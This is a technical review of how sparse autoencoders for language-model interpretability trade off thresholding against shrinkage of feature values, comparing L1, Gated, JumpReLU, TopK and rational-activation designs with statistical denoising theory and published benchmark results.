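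Martin and Walker report a similar pattern for 500 signals, 25 of them non-zero. At signal values of 3, 4 and 5, hard thresholding had total errors of 175, 142 and 70, while Johnstone and Silverman's posterior mean had 103, 96 and 93. Hard thresholding beat the posterior mean only at 5, where the Laplace slab shrinks signals unnecessarily. Martin and Walker's own estimate, the activity probability times y, had errors of 139, 99 and 54, so it also beat the posterior mean only at 5.

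The reversal also occurs in regression, where the coefficients interact. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani compared the LASSO with best subset selection in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (2017). Best subset selection finds the least-squares fit with at most k non-zero coefficients, and it is the same as the AbsTopK rule when the directions are orthonormal. They varied the signal-to-noise ratio from 0.05 to 6, defining it as the variance of the predictable part of the response divided by the noise variance. They tuned every method on a separate validation set and averaged the results over ten repetitions.

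With 100 observations and 10 candidate predictors, 5 of them relevant, the LASSO predicted better than best subset selection at signal-to-noise ratios below about 1.22 and worse above that. With 500 observations and 100 predictors, again 5 relevant, the crossover was at about 0.42. These ratios describe the whole regression and are not comparable with s. After adjusting for the number of observations and the correlation between predictors, the relevant coefficients at the two crossovers are roughly 3.3 and 4.3 times the noise in their estimates, which is the range where the ranking of the scalar rules changes.

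With 1,000 predictors and at most 100 observations, best subset selection often failed to overtake the LASSO at any signal-to-noise ratio tested. Hastie and colleagues note that they gave its solver only three minutes per subset size, which may have held it back. They also consider a ratio of 6 unrealistic for noisy observational data, where they find that predictors typically explain about 20% of the variance. This corresponds to a ratio of about 0.25, which is below both crossovers.

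Zheng, Maleki and colleagues (2015), in *Does $\ell_p$-minimization outperform $\ell_1$-minimization?*, studied the recovery of a long sparse vector from random measurements using penalties of the form λ·Σ|xᵢ|^p, with p from 0 (the L0 penalty) to 1 (the L1 penalty). With the best threshold for each p, L0 had the smallest error when the measurement noise was very small, and L1 had the smallest error when the noise was very large.

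Zheng and colleagues' formulas give the gain at low noise. With a 5% activity rate and half as many measurements as unknowns, the noise variance in each scalar reading settles at 1.11 times the measurement noise variance for any p below 1, and at 1.69 times for L1. The algorithm needs a good starting point to achieve this gain. From a bad start, and on the worst signal, they found only a minor improvement over L1. Their link between the algorithm and the exact minimiser of the penalised error also relies on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that lacks a full proof.

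Other theory extends the penalties to p = 2, which shrinks every reading by the same factor and sets none to zero. *Signal-to-noise ratio aware minimax analysis of sparse linear regression* cites results in which the best p moves from 0 towards 2 as the signal weakens. The scalar calculation gives the same order. Among the simple rules, hard thresholding is best at s = 10, soft thresholding at s = 2 and the linear rule at s = 0.5.

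### Separating selection from shrinkage

Mazumder, Radchenko and Dedieu (2017), in *Subset Selection with Shrinkage*, give two reasons why best subset selection fails on weak signals. It searches aggressively, so it often picks the wrong predictors, and it does not shrink the coefficients of those it picks. In their example, every true coefficient is zero. Best subset selection picks the k predictors that best fit the noise and leaves their coefficients unshrunk, which gives the worst prediction of any least-squares fit with at most k predictors.

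Their remedy keeps the limit of k non-zero coefficients and adds an L1 or L2 penalty on the coefficients' sizes, so one setting controls selection and another controls shrinkage. They tried it on 2,000 real predictors from a leukemia dataset of 72 observations, with a simulated response that depended on 10 of the predictors at a signal-to-noise ratio of 2. Best subset selection reached its best prediction with 3 predictors and overfitted with 4 or more, while the LASSO needed about 30 to reach its best. The combined method with an L1 penalty predicted best overall, using 8 predictors.

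Hastie and colleagues reached a similar result with a simplified form of the relaxed LASSO. It selects predictors with the LASSO, refits their coefficients by least squares, and returns a weighted average of the two sets of coefficients. In nearly every setting it performed at least as well as the other methods, matching the LASSO on weak signals and best subset selection on strong ones.

For a single reading, the relaxed LASSO returns zero below a threshold and shrinks larger readings by an offset smaller than the threshold. With ε = 0.1 and s = 4, the best such rule has a threshold of about 2.6, an offset of about 0.66 and an error of 0.234. This closes about 40% of the gap between the hard rule's error and the minimum of 0.207. The rest of the gap remains because the rule still returns zero for doubtful readings and shrinks a reading of 3 by as much as a reading of 10.

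## Whether shrinkage is a flaw or part of the best estimate

The posterior mean shrinks every reading, and the simplified relaxed LASSO came closer to it than either threshold rule because it shrinks a little. Yet researchers adopted gates in sparse autoencoders largely to remove shrinkage. These facts are compatible because shrinkage has two causes. An L1 penalty subtracts an offset from every active value, even when the reading contains no noise. Noise makes some shrinkage optimal even without a penalty, an effect statisticians call regression dilution.

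### The offset from the penalty

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, credit Wright and Sharkey with raising awareness of shrinkage in SAEs. In February 2024, Wright and Sharkey explained the effect, which they call feature suppression, with a single feature that is either absent or present at strength g. The SAE detects it perfectly and only has to choose the value f to give it. When the feature is present, the loss is

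(f − g)²/d + c·f,

where d is the dimension of the activation vector and c is their penalty weight (not the scaling factor of the posterior mean). The slope 2(f − g)/d + c is zero at

f = g − cd/2.

This is soft thresholding with τ = cd/2. How often the feature occurs makes no difference, because an absent feature adds nothing to the loss. In Wright and Sharkey's later experiment, c was 0.002 and d was 512, so τ would be 0.51. A feature of strength 5 would lose about a tenth of its value, a feature of strength 1 would lose about half, and one weaker than 0.51 would never activate. The example contains no noise, so subtracting τ does not improve the estimate.

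### Regression dilution

Noise can cause shrinkage even without a penalty. Suppose a feature is certainly active, its strengths vary around zero with standard deviation s, and we fit a straight line to predict the true value x from the reading y. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) describes how noise in the input stretches the cloud of plotted points horizontally but not vertically, which flattens the fitted line. Predictions then move towards the mean, and high values are underestimated.

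Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, derive the size of this effect in a review of shrinkage methods in economics. Their example is the effect of individual schools on test scores. If a researcher uses noisy estimates of school quality to predict a later outcome, the slope shrinks by the factor

variance of the true values / (variance of the true values + variance of the noise).

With noise variance 1, this is s²/(1 + s²), the factor by which the posterior mean scales clear readings. The flattening that a regression analyst regards as a bias is therefore the right amount of shrinkage for denoising.

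The two kinds of shrinkage depend on noise in different ways. The table gives the estimates for a reading of 8 from an active feature whose strength has a standard deviation of 4.

| Standard deviation of the noise | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft threshold with an offset of 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Best estimate | 8 | 7.5 | 6.4 | 4 |

Under the earlier rough estimate of interference in a 1,000-dimensional space, dilution in an SAE would reduce clear readings by about 5% when 50 other features are active and by about 17% when 200 are.

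### Feature suppression in Pythia-70m

Wright and Sharkey trained L1-penalised SAEs with 2,048 features on the six layers of Pythia-70m, a small open language model. They measured suppression by dividing the length of each reconstruction by the length of its input. They then froze the encoder, so that each input still activated the same features, gave each feature a multiplier, and trained the multipliers and the decoder without the penalty.

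| Average length ratio | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Decoder retrained without the penalty | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The retraining cut the squared error by 9% and recovered 24% of the perplexity gap. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, and the gap is the increase when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. Retraining the multipliers alone cut the error by 6% and recovered 16% of the gap, while continuing the original training achieved almost nothing. Wright and Sharkey also tried retraining the encoder, but far more features became active because no penalty remained to keep the code sparse.

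In layer 5, features that fired more often needed a larger upward correction, which contradicts their formula's prediction that every feature loses the same amount however often it fires. The correlation between a feature's multiplier and the logarithm of its frequency was 0.79, and still 0.65 after controlling for the feature's typical strength.

Wright and Sharkey had considered a link between frequency and regression dilution, since interference is more likely to have caused any given activation of a rarer feature. They expected no relationship in this experiment because dilution arises in the encoder, which they had frozen. In the scalar model, however, false alarms do affect a multiplier trained on reconstruction. With s = 4 and a soft threshold of 2, the multiplier with the smallest average error is 1.35 for a feature active on 10% of inputs, 1.19 at 1% and 0.53 at 0.1%. The penalty's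 offset raises the best multiplier and false alarms lower it, and the false alarms outweigh the offset when the feature is rare enough. This matches the direction of the correlation Wright and Sharkey found, though other differences between common and rare features could also produce it.

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the L1 penalty but sets its weight for each feature from a running average of that feature's activity. Consistently active features get almost no penalty and so avoid the offset. Features that stay inactive early in training get the maximum weight, which effectively removes them from the model. The posterior mean also shrinks rare features more, but it never eliminates them.

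### How Gated SAEs separate detection from size

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues changed the architecture instead. Their Gated SAE computes two numbers for each feature.

- The gate is a weighted sum of the activation vector plus an offset. The feature is active if the result is positive.
- The magnitude uses the same weights multiplied by a learned scale, plus an offset of its own. It becomes the feature's value if the gate is open.

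The L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of the gate's result. The gate's result affects the output only through whether it is positive, so shrinking it does not shrink the feature's value. Together, the gate and magnitude are equivalent to a JumpReLU whose threshold is the magnitude's offset minus the learned scale times the gate's offset. If the scale is 1, the magnitude's offset is 0 and the gate's offset is −2, the threshold is 2.

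The reconstruction error cannot train the gate directly, just as it cannot train JumpReLU's threshold, and the penalty alone would switch off every feature. The training loss therefore includes a second reconstruction that uses the gate's positive values as feature values. This second reconstruction is subject to the L1 offset, but its gradients do not reach the decoder.

### A measure that leaves out necessary shrinkage

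Wright and Sharkey's length ratio cannot distinguish shrinkage caused by the penalty from the shrinkage that any imperfect reconstruction needs. Suppose a reconstruction is as long as its input but points 30 degrees away from it. Multiplying the reconstruction by 0.87, the cosine of 30 degrees, brings it as close to the input as scaling can, so the ideal length ratio would be 0.87.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues therefore defined the relative reconstruction bias, γ, as the number by which one should divide all of an SAE's reconstructions to minimise the squared error. If a is the activation vector and â its reconstruction, this works out as

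γ = (average of ‖â‖²) / (average of â·a).

A γ of 1 means that rescaling the reconstructions doesn't help, and a γ of 0.8 means that they should be 25% longer. When γ is 1, the average of ‖â‖² equals the average of ‖a‖² minus the average squared error. An SAE with γ = 1 that leaves 14% of the squared length unexplained should therefore produce reconstructions about 0.93 times as long as their inputs. Most of the length ratios in Pythia-70m after the retraining were close to 0.93, so they need not indicate remaining suppression.

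In the forum discussion of the first version of *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), the interpretability researcher Sam Marks noticed a mistake in the formula for γ, the paper's measure of shrinkage. Marks also observed that whenever two vectors of equal length point in different directions, shrinking either one brings it closer to the other, and wondered whether the usual measures of shrinkage capture anything real. Rohin Shah, a co-author, replied that γ was defined for this reason, to capture only the bias from the L1 penalty and exclude the inherent need to shrink an imperfect reconstruction. Shah expected that a plain ratio of squared lengths would be below 1 even for Gated SAEs. Rajamanoharan then corrected the formula. The error had been small because the two versions agree when γ is 1, and the revised plots supported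 the same conclusions.

Those plots show γ close to 1 for Gated SAEs and below 1 for L1-trained ones, whose bias grows with the penalty. The result holds on both models tested, a one-layer language model and Pythia-2.8B.

The training objectives explain both results. Measure a and â from the decoder's offset, and multiply all the feature values of a trained SAE by a number t. If training has converged, moving t slightly away from 1 cannot lower the loss. For an L1-trained SAE with decoder directions of length 1 and penalty weight λ, this condition gives

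γ = A / (A + λB/2),

where A is the average of ‖â‖² and B is the average sum of the feature values. Any positive λ makes γ smaller than 1. In a Gated SAE, t changes only the magnitudes, which carry no penalty, so the second term disappears and γ is 1.

A γ of 1 is thus a sign that the magnitudes minimise reconstruction error without interference from the penalty. The feature values may still differ from the true strengths on average, because training on reconstruction builds regression dilution into the learned scale when the pre-activations are noisy.

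The table shows the difference in the scalar model with ε = 0.1, s = 4 and the best threshold for each rule. It lists γ against the clean value x and against the noisy reading y.

| Rule | γ against x | γ against y | Average error | Average error after the best rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft threshold, τ = 1.31 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.259 | 0.241 |
| Hard threshold, θ = 2.82 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.253 | 0.242 |
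| Posterior mean | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.207 | 0.207 |

The posterior mean is unbiased relative to the clean value, while the hard threshold returns values 9% too large. Relative to the noisy reading y, the hard threshold appears unbiased and the posterior mean appears to shrink too much. If the noise in an SAE comes from interference, the reconstruction target doesn't contain that noise, so the comparison with the clean value is the closer analogy. If the activation vector contains noise of its own, γ behaves more like the comparison with y.

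Because γ is one number for the whole dictionary, it can also hide errors that cancel between features. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate calibration slope for each feature and sign on activations from Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. The median slope was about 1.00 for AbsTopK and about 2 to 3 for their own two-sided Gated SAE. They attribute the larger slopes to a mismatch in scale between the step that selects features and the step that sizes them, not to the L1 penalty. They also note that AbsTopK's slope of 1 follows automatically from its lack of a learnable threshold. Separating detection from size estimation removes the penalty's offset, but it doesn't guarantee that each feature's values are on the right scale.

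### Why rescaling alone does not close the gap

Shrinkage does not seem to be the main defect of L1 training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze an SAE trained with L1 on the one-layer model and learned only a new scale and offset for the size of each feature. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the Gated SAE in how well the language model predicted text from the reconstructions.

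They concluded that most of the benefit comes from better directions, so the L1 penalty can distort the directions an SAE learns as well as its feature strengths. A further test compared the decoders alone, using a search algorithm called gradient pursuit to choose the features and their strengths for each input from the trained decoder directions. Gated decoders had a small advantage at most levels of sparsity. The best L1-trained decoder was comparable to the best gated one, but its SAE had about 99 active features per input, compared with about 20 for the gated SAE. L1-trained SAEs with weaker penalties often had better decoders than those with stronger ones, which is expected if the penalty distorts the directions.

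Rescaling also has limited value in the scalar model, but for a different reason. The scalar model cannot represent errors in the directions, yet in the table above the best rescaling closes only about a third of the gap between the soft threshold and the posterior mean, and about a quarter of the gap for the hard threshold. This is because a single multiplier corrects the average size but cannot shrink doubtful readings more than clear ones.

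### Re-optimising the sizes for a fixed set of active features

When Gao and colleagues re-optimised feature values while keeping the decoder and the set of active features fixed, the values rose on average in L1-trained SAEs but not in TopK SAEs. This refinement improved the language model's predictions and noticeably lowered reconstruction error for both types of SAE.

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) repeated the test on a small artificial model that compresses 32 sparse features into 8 dimensions. Both SAEs had about four active features per input.

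| SAE | Average change in active values | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | +22.5% | 91.2% |
| TopK | −0.05% | 64.8% |

The L1 result shows the expected offset. In the TopK result, refinement removed about two thirds of the error without changing the average value, so values can be right on average and still be wrong on most individual inputs. Refinement has an advantage over an encoder because it adjusts all the active values jointly until they fit the input, while the encoder computes each one in a single step. Some improvement is guaranteed because the search can always keep the original values. The percentages probably don't carry over to language models, since four adjustable values can fit much of a vector with eight entries.

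An estimator that shrinks correctly should also show an average change of zero under refinement. When ε = 0.1 and s = 4, 54 readings in 1,000 pass a gate at 2.82, and their true values, measured in the direction of the reading, average 4.56. A soft threshold at 2.82 returns 2.28 on average, so a refinement that recovered the true values would double that average. The hard threshold returns the readings unchanged, with an average of 5.10, which refinement would lower. The posterior mean returns 4.56 on average, so refinement would change individual values without moving the average.

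The test therefore detects the penalty's offset but not regression dilution. A TopK SAE can pass it because training sets its encoder's scale, which can include any shrinkage needed because of interference. If the activation vector itself contained the noise and the directions were orthonormal, refinement would return the noisy readings, and a plain hard threshold would also pass.

Gates remove the offset, which is a defect of L1 training. But a rule that returns each kept reading unchanged is not the optimal denoiser, because on any fixed set of kept readings the best value to return is the posterior mean, which is smaller than the reading on average.

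### When unshrunk values are preferable

An interpretability researcher may object that low squared error is the wrong goal. To measure how strongly a feature responds to a text, the researcher wants an estimate that is right on average for that text. Averaging over many similar texts reduces random noise but does not remove systematic bias. The table gives the average estimate at three fixed true values, again with ε = 0.1, s = 4 and the best thresholds.

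| Average estimate at true value x | x = 2 | x = 4 | x = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged reading | 2.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| Hard threshold | 0.70 | 3.72 | 8.00 |
| Posterior mean | 0.78 | 3.41 | 7.53 |
| Soft threshold | 0.84 | 2.69 | 6.69 |

The reply is correct for strong features, where the hard threshold is the only one of the three denoisers without a bias. For weak features, the hard threshold has the largest bias of the three, because it drops most of them. Under Gaussian noise, the reading itself is the only function of the reading that is unbiased at every true value, so no sparse rule can avoid bias entirely.

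Bias also returns when someone looks only at the features that passed the gate, as in a list of active features with their strengths. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on choosing the best arm of a randomised experiment, explains why. An average that is unbiased for each arm tends to be too high for the winning arm, because luck helped it win. In the scalar example, the kept readings overstate the true values by about 12%, roughly half from false alarms and half from noise in readings of active features.

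Hull and Kolesár recommend choosing between shrunk and unshrunk estimates according to how the estimates will be used. They favour shrinkage for reporting many individual effects accurately and for sorting schools or teachers into high and low performers. They advise against it for describing how much the true effects vary. In their data on elementary schools, the variance of the shrunk estimates was about 21% below their direct estimate of the true variance. The variance of unshrunk estimates is too high because it includes noise, so Hull and Kolesár subtract an estimate of the noise variance.

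The same reasoning applies to comparisons between groups. If a researcher asks whether a feature is stronger in French legal texts than in French novels, the feature's value is the outcome. Random noise in an outcome does not bias the difference between group averages, but multiplying every value by 0.8 reduces that difference by 20%. Unshrunk values are therefore better here, provided the gate has not dropped many weak activations.

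When feature values are instead used as predictors, for instance of whether the model will refuse a request, noise in the unshrunk values flattens the fitted slope by the dilution factor. Posterior means can correct this if a regression of the true values on them has a slope of 1. *Empirical Bayes shrinkage (mostly) does not correct the measurement error in regression* (2025) identifies this condition as the basis for using posterior means as predictors. Hull and Kolesár do not recommend relying on this correction, because it generally fails when some estimates are noisier than others and the true values are related to the noise level. SAE features probably do differ in noise, since some have many more close neighbours than others.

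## Whether gates bring sparse autoencoders closer to the optimal denoiser

Researchers don't know the true feature values inside a language model, so they can't measure an SAE's denoising error there directly. They can get indirect evidence by comparing the reconstruction errors of different SAEs at the same L0, since any SAE reconstructs better when it may use more features. They can also train the shape of the activation function along with the weights and measure how much the error falls. If gates are already close to the best possible rule, this extra training should help a gated SAE little and an L1-trained SAE a lot.

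### Reconstruction error at equal L0

Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced JumpReLU SAEs in July 2024. They trained SAEs with 131,000 features on activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B, at three sites in each of layers 9, 20 and 31, using 8 billion tokens per SAE. They mainly measured how much worse the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. At equal L0, JumpReLU SAEs were consistently more faithful than Gated SAEs and as good as or slightly better than TopK SAEs. Five human raters found the features of all three about equally interpretable. Rajamanoharan and colleagues called the result a "mild improvement" and noted that it came from a single model.

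All three designs in that comparison are gates, so it shows which gate reconstructs best but not whether gates beat the L1-trained ReLU SAE. Later releases have used gates anyway. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Google's Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 use JumpReLU, Llama Scope uses TopK, and the L1-trained SAE now serves mainly as a baseline. The 2026 Qwen3 release, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, also uses JumpReLU, but that choice was based on the earlier evidence of a slight advantage and not on a new comparison, so it adds little independent support.

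*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* includes ReLU in its comparison of SAEs from SAEBench, a public benchmark suite, on layer 8 of Pythia-160m, a small open language model. The table gives squared error times 100 for SAEs with 4,096 features, with the exact L0 in brackets.

| Approximate L0 | ReLU with L1 penalty | JumpReLU | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.68 (44) | 2.62 (38) | 2.50 (40) |
| 80 | 3.04 (79) | 1.98 (75) | 1.91 (80) |
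| 330 | 1.55 (336) | 0.56 (326) | 0.54 (320) |

Gates cut the error by about a third at the sparse end and by almost two thirds at the dense end. The two gates differ little, and TopK's error is slightly lower here.

The gap widens on Pythia, whereas in the scalar model false alarms make the hard threshold worse than the soft one when both keep many readings. This is probably because reconstruction error does not penalize false alarms as a denoising error would. With over 300 active directions in a 768-dimensional space, a feature absent from the input can still help reconstruct the activation vector.

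### Training the shape of the activation function

Naiyu Yin and Yue Yu published the first version of *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* in June 2026. Maosen Tang and Alex Townsend joined as co-authors for the second version and contributed to its theory. The paper replaces the fixed activation function with a rational function, the ratio of two polynomials, and sets negative outputs to zero. The numerator has degree 9 and the denominator degree 8. With an input scale and an output scale, this gives 20 trainable parameters, which all features share. The denominator is always at least 1, so the function has no poles.

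Training starts from a finished SAE, the teacher, and copies its weights.

- For a ReLU teacher, the rational function starts as a straight line. With negative results set to zero, the new SAE is identical to the old one.
- For a JumpReLU teacher, one shared curve cannot have thousands of different jump heights. The researchers therefore divide each feature's pre-activation by its threshold and multiply its decoder direction by the same number. Every feature then needs the same jump, which a steep but smooth curve approximates.
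- A TopK teacher has no fixed threshold, so they use the average size of the k-th largest pre-activation as the threshold for all features.

From these starts, the new SAE reproduces a gated teacher's reconstruction error to within 1–3%.

They then retrain all the weights and the curve on 20.5 million tokens, about 4% of the teacher's original training budget. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty for deviating from the teacher's L0. If the final L0 misses the target by more than 1%, they adjust the target and train again, up to three more times.

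Extra training alone might lower the error, so as a control the researchers ran the same procedure with the curve frozen and trained only the encoder and decoder. The results for Pythia-160m with 4,096 features, again as squared error times 100, are below.

| Teacher | L0 | Teacher's error | Retrained, curve frozen | Retrained, curve trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 122 | 2.60 | 2.54 | 1.69 |
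| JumpReLU | 155 | 1.34 | 1.33 | 1.31 |
| TopK | 160 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.24 |

Each new SAE has an L0 within 1.5% of its teacher's, but the ReLU teacher is sparser than the other two, so only comparisons within a row are fair. Error fell by 35% overall for the ReLU teacher, compared with 2% for JumpReLU and 5% for TopK. Changing the curve accounts for 93% of the gain over the ReLU teacher. The rise in the language model's prediction loss followed the same pattern, falling from 0.404 to 0.187 for the ReLU teacher and from 0.125 to 0.105 for TopK, and staying at 0.116 for JumpReLU.

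The frozen ReLU run also helps to locate the cause of shrinkage. Its loss has no L1 penalty, yet the error barely changed. A ReLU can keep its L0 low only through a negative encoder offset, which itself shrinks active values. Training the curve with an L1 penalty for sparsity also brought no gain, as the new SAEs only matched the teacher's existing trade-off between error and L0. The large gain needs both a flexible curve and a penalty that ignores the size of the values.

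### How general the result is

The pattern held for most of the SAEs tested. On Pythia-160m, Yin and colleagues retrained 51 SAEs of three widths, from 4,096 to 65,536 features. The error fell for all 15 ReLU teachers and for 32 of the 36 gated ones. It was unchanged for three of the other gated teachers and rose slightly for one. On Gemma-2-2B, the error fell for all 18 ReLU teachers and 27 of 36 gated ones.

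Retraining also brings the ReLU SAEs closer to the gated ones. At the three L0 levels in the first table, the retrained SAEs have errors of 2.75, 2.12 and 0.58, so retraining closes 79%, 81% and 96% of the gap between ReLU and TopK. The remaining gap at low L0 may come from the directions, because the short retraining starts from those learned with the L1 penalty.

GPT-2 small is an exception, where the retraining lowered the error of a ReLU teacher by only 3% and that of a TopK teacher by 9%. The comparison is loose because the two teachers come from different groups and have different widths and L0 values, but it shows that the large advantage of ReLU teachers is not universal. The retraining still reduced prediction loss more for the ReLU teacher (29%) than for the TopK teacher (16%).

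The gains also grow with L0. For ReLU teachers of width 4,096, the reduction rises from 25% at an L0 of about 40 to 63% at 336, and for TopK teachers from under 1% at 20 to 13% at 640. The researchers have a partial theory for gated teachers. A shared curve can lower the error if, among active features, the unexplained part of the activation vector depends systematically on the pre-activation. Similarly, in the scalar model, a hard threshold returns y when the average true value is m(y), so a curved correction can lower the error unless m(y) is proportional to y.

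### Reading the learned curve

When training starts from a ReLU, the activation curve develops a smooth jump at the origin. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* interprets this jump as the correction for L1 shrinkage that JumpReLU has built in. The curve keeps a sharp gate near the original threshold if training starts from a gated activation.

The scalar model gives a rough estimate of how much a free curve should reduce the error. We set ε = 0.1 and place the gate at the best hard threshold, so that the soft and hard rules keep the same readings. Each rule gets its best constant multiplier, because retraining the encoder can change the scale. We then replace the values inside the gate with the posterior mean, which is the best possible choice. The table compares the resulting drop in error with the drop on Pythia-160m between the frozen run and the trained one.

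| Starting rule | Scalar model, s = 4 | Scalar model, s = 2 | Pythia-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft threshold or ReLU | 33% | 13% | 33% |
| Hard threshold | 4% | under 2% | 2% (JumpReLU), 4% (TopK) |

The exact match at s = 4 is partly luck, since there is no particular reason to use that value for Pythia. The contrast between the rows is more informative. It appears at both signal strengths and is consistent with the view that gates already capture most of the improvement possible with one shared activation function.

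That is weaker than showing that the learned curve is a posterior mean, and the researchers do not compare the two. A jump followed by a nearly straight line would fit a hard threshold, while a posterior mean inside a gate starts at a fraction of the reading and climbs steeply towards it. A smooth jump could come from either. Its smoothness is weak evidence because a rational function with no poles cannot jump vertically. The researchers also avoided very steep initial curves because those drifted during retraining.

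The experiment also restricts what training can find. It uses one curve for every feature, although the best curve depends on how often a feature is active and how strong it is. The encoder can shift and stretch the curve for each feature but cannot change its shape. Matching the teacher's L0 also rules out the exact posterior mean, which is never zero. The small gains for gated SAEs therefore do not show how far those SAEs are from the unrestricted optimum.

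### When the wrong L0 gives the wrong features

Comparing SAEs at equal L0 is fair only if that L0 suits the data. David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso tested this in *Sparse but Wrong*, using artificial data with known features. Their main example has 50 features with orthogonal directions in 100 dimensions, and 11 are active on average. BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every learned direction was a mixture of features, and with an L0 of 18, many were still correct.

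Mixing reduces the reconstruction error because active features are correlated. Suppose that features A and B both have the value 1 when active, that B is active on 70% of the inputs where A is, and that the budget allows only A. On the inputs where A is active, leaving B out gives an average squared error of 0.7 along B's direction. Adding 0.7 of B's direction to A's decoder direction lowers this error to 0.21, but A's direction then represents a blend of two concepts. When features tend to exclude each other, minimizing the error instead adds a negative amount of one feature's direction to the other's.

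In the example with 50 features, an SAE with the true directions and an L0 limited to 5 has a squared error of 4.88, against 2.73 for the trained SAE with mixed directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so gradient descent moves away from it even if training starts there. A researcher who compared SAE designs in the standard way, by plotting reconstruction error against L0, would therefore reject the correct SAE.

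This weakens the evidence from reconstruction, including the comparison between ReLU and gates at an L0 of 40, because part of any measured gain could come from better mixtures of directions. Mixing does not explain that result away, since both kinds of SAE can use it to lower their error. A free curve also helped ReLU teachers at every L0 tested.

The right L0 for a language model is unknown. As a guide, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the average overlap between decoder directions, which should be smallest when the SAE mixes features least. In their artificial data, the overlap is smallest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rises sharply below an L0 of about 200, and classifiers that use a few SAE features also perform best near that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. For one Gemma layer, the overlap stays close to its minimum over a wide range of L0, so the method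 is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the right one.

JumpReLU SAEs, which learn their thresholds, were less sensitive to a poorly chosen sparsity setting. On artificial data, their L0 stayed near the true value over a wide range of penalty weights. On Gemma-2-2B, they clearly outperformed BatchTopK in the classification test at high L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect the reason is that each feature has its own threshold. This is consistent with the scalar model, in which rarer features need higher thresholds.

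### Noise before the gate

The scalar model assumes a noisy reading, and variational SAEs add noise to readings on purpose. The encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each feature, draws a random value from that normal distribution, and then applies the gate. The noise is meant to limit how much information each feature can carry and so favour more general features. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, 2025) tested variational SAEs with 2,048 features and k = 256 on a one-layer language model, training 13 copies of most configurations.

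With TopK, the noise changed which features the SAE selected. Baker and Li passed the same activation vector through the encoder twice and divided the number of features selected both times by the number selected at least once. This overlap rose from 0.075 to 0.29 as the noise decreased, compared with 0.067 for two random selections. The selections changed because many features lie very close to the cutoff. In an ordinary trained TopK SAE, the last feature kept and the first one dropped differ by a median of 0.0001, while the smallest noise their design allowed had a standard deviation of 0.05.

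The share of variance explained by the reconstruction fell from 0.90 without noise to 0.33 in the main noisy configuration. Removing the penalty that accompanies the noise recovered only 3.9% of that drop.

JumpReLU's selections were steadier, with an overlap of about 0.7 at moderate noise, but its L0 drifted from the target of 256 to between 122 and 331. In the runs whose L0 stayed near the target, explained variance rose from 0.68 to 0.79 as the noise fell, but the overlap hardly changed. Unstable selection therefore cannot explain all the damage, and noise in the sizes of the kept values probably contributes.

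These experiments show that a hard cutoff performs poorly when its readings are uncertain, but they do not test the posterior mean. Interference is fixed for a given input, whereas their noise changes on every pass, and the design does no averaging. Baker and Li also used a normal prior, which has no mass at zero, and suggested a spike-and-slab prior as an alternative. The experiments cover only one small model, one layer and one dictionary size.

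### Tests with known features

Artificial data could answer this question more directly because the true value of every feature is known. Existing studies have mostly used it to check feature directions and which features are active. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) generated activation vectors in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, with 20 features active on average. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (which use nested dictionaries) explained 67–73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. TopK recovered them nearly perfectly in one of the two versions of the data.

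The scalar model suggests why this test is so hard. With 20 active features of typical size 1, the interference in a reading has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so a typical active feature gives a reading only about two standard deviations above zero. Dozens of the 3,180 inactive features would give readings at least as high. No threshold could separate the active features from the inactive ones, even if the encoder used the correct directions.

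*SynthSAEBench* scores SAEs on reconstruction, on how well their directions match the true ones, on how accurately features detect their targets, and on sparsity, but not on the squared error between learned and true feature values. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same data to check other benchmarks. It includes 35 SAEs, covering five designs at seven L0 levels, and an oracle that returns the exact true values of the features it covers. Baker and Li report that a score based on removing spurious correlations ranked the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, so a better result on that score need not mean a smaller denoising error.

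Existing measures of size use the reconstruction as their standard. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a shrinkage ratio, the summed absolute size of the reconstruction divided by that of the original, so a ratio of 1 means that magnitude is preserved. Like Wright and Sharkey's length ratio, it includes the shrinkage that any imperfect reconstruction needs. Bal worked with known features, but Bal's refinement test compares feature values with those that best reconstruct the input.

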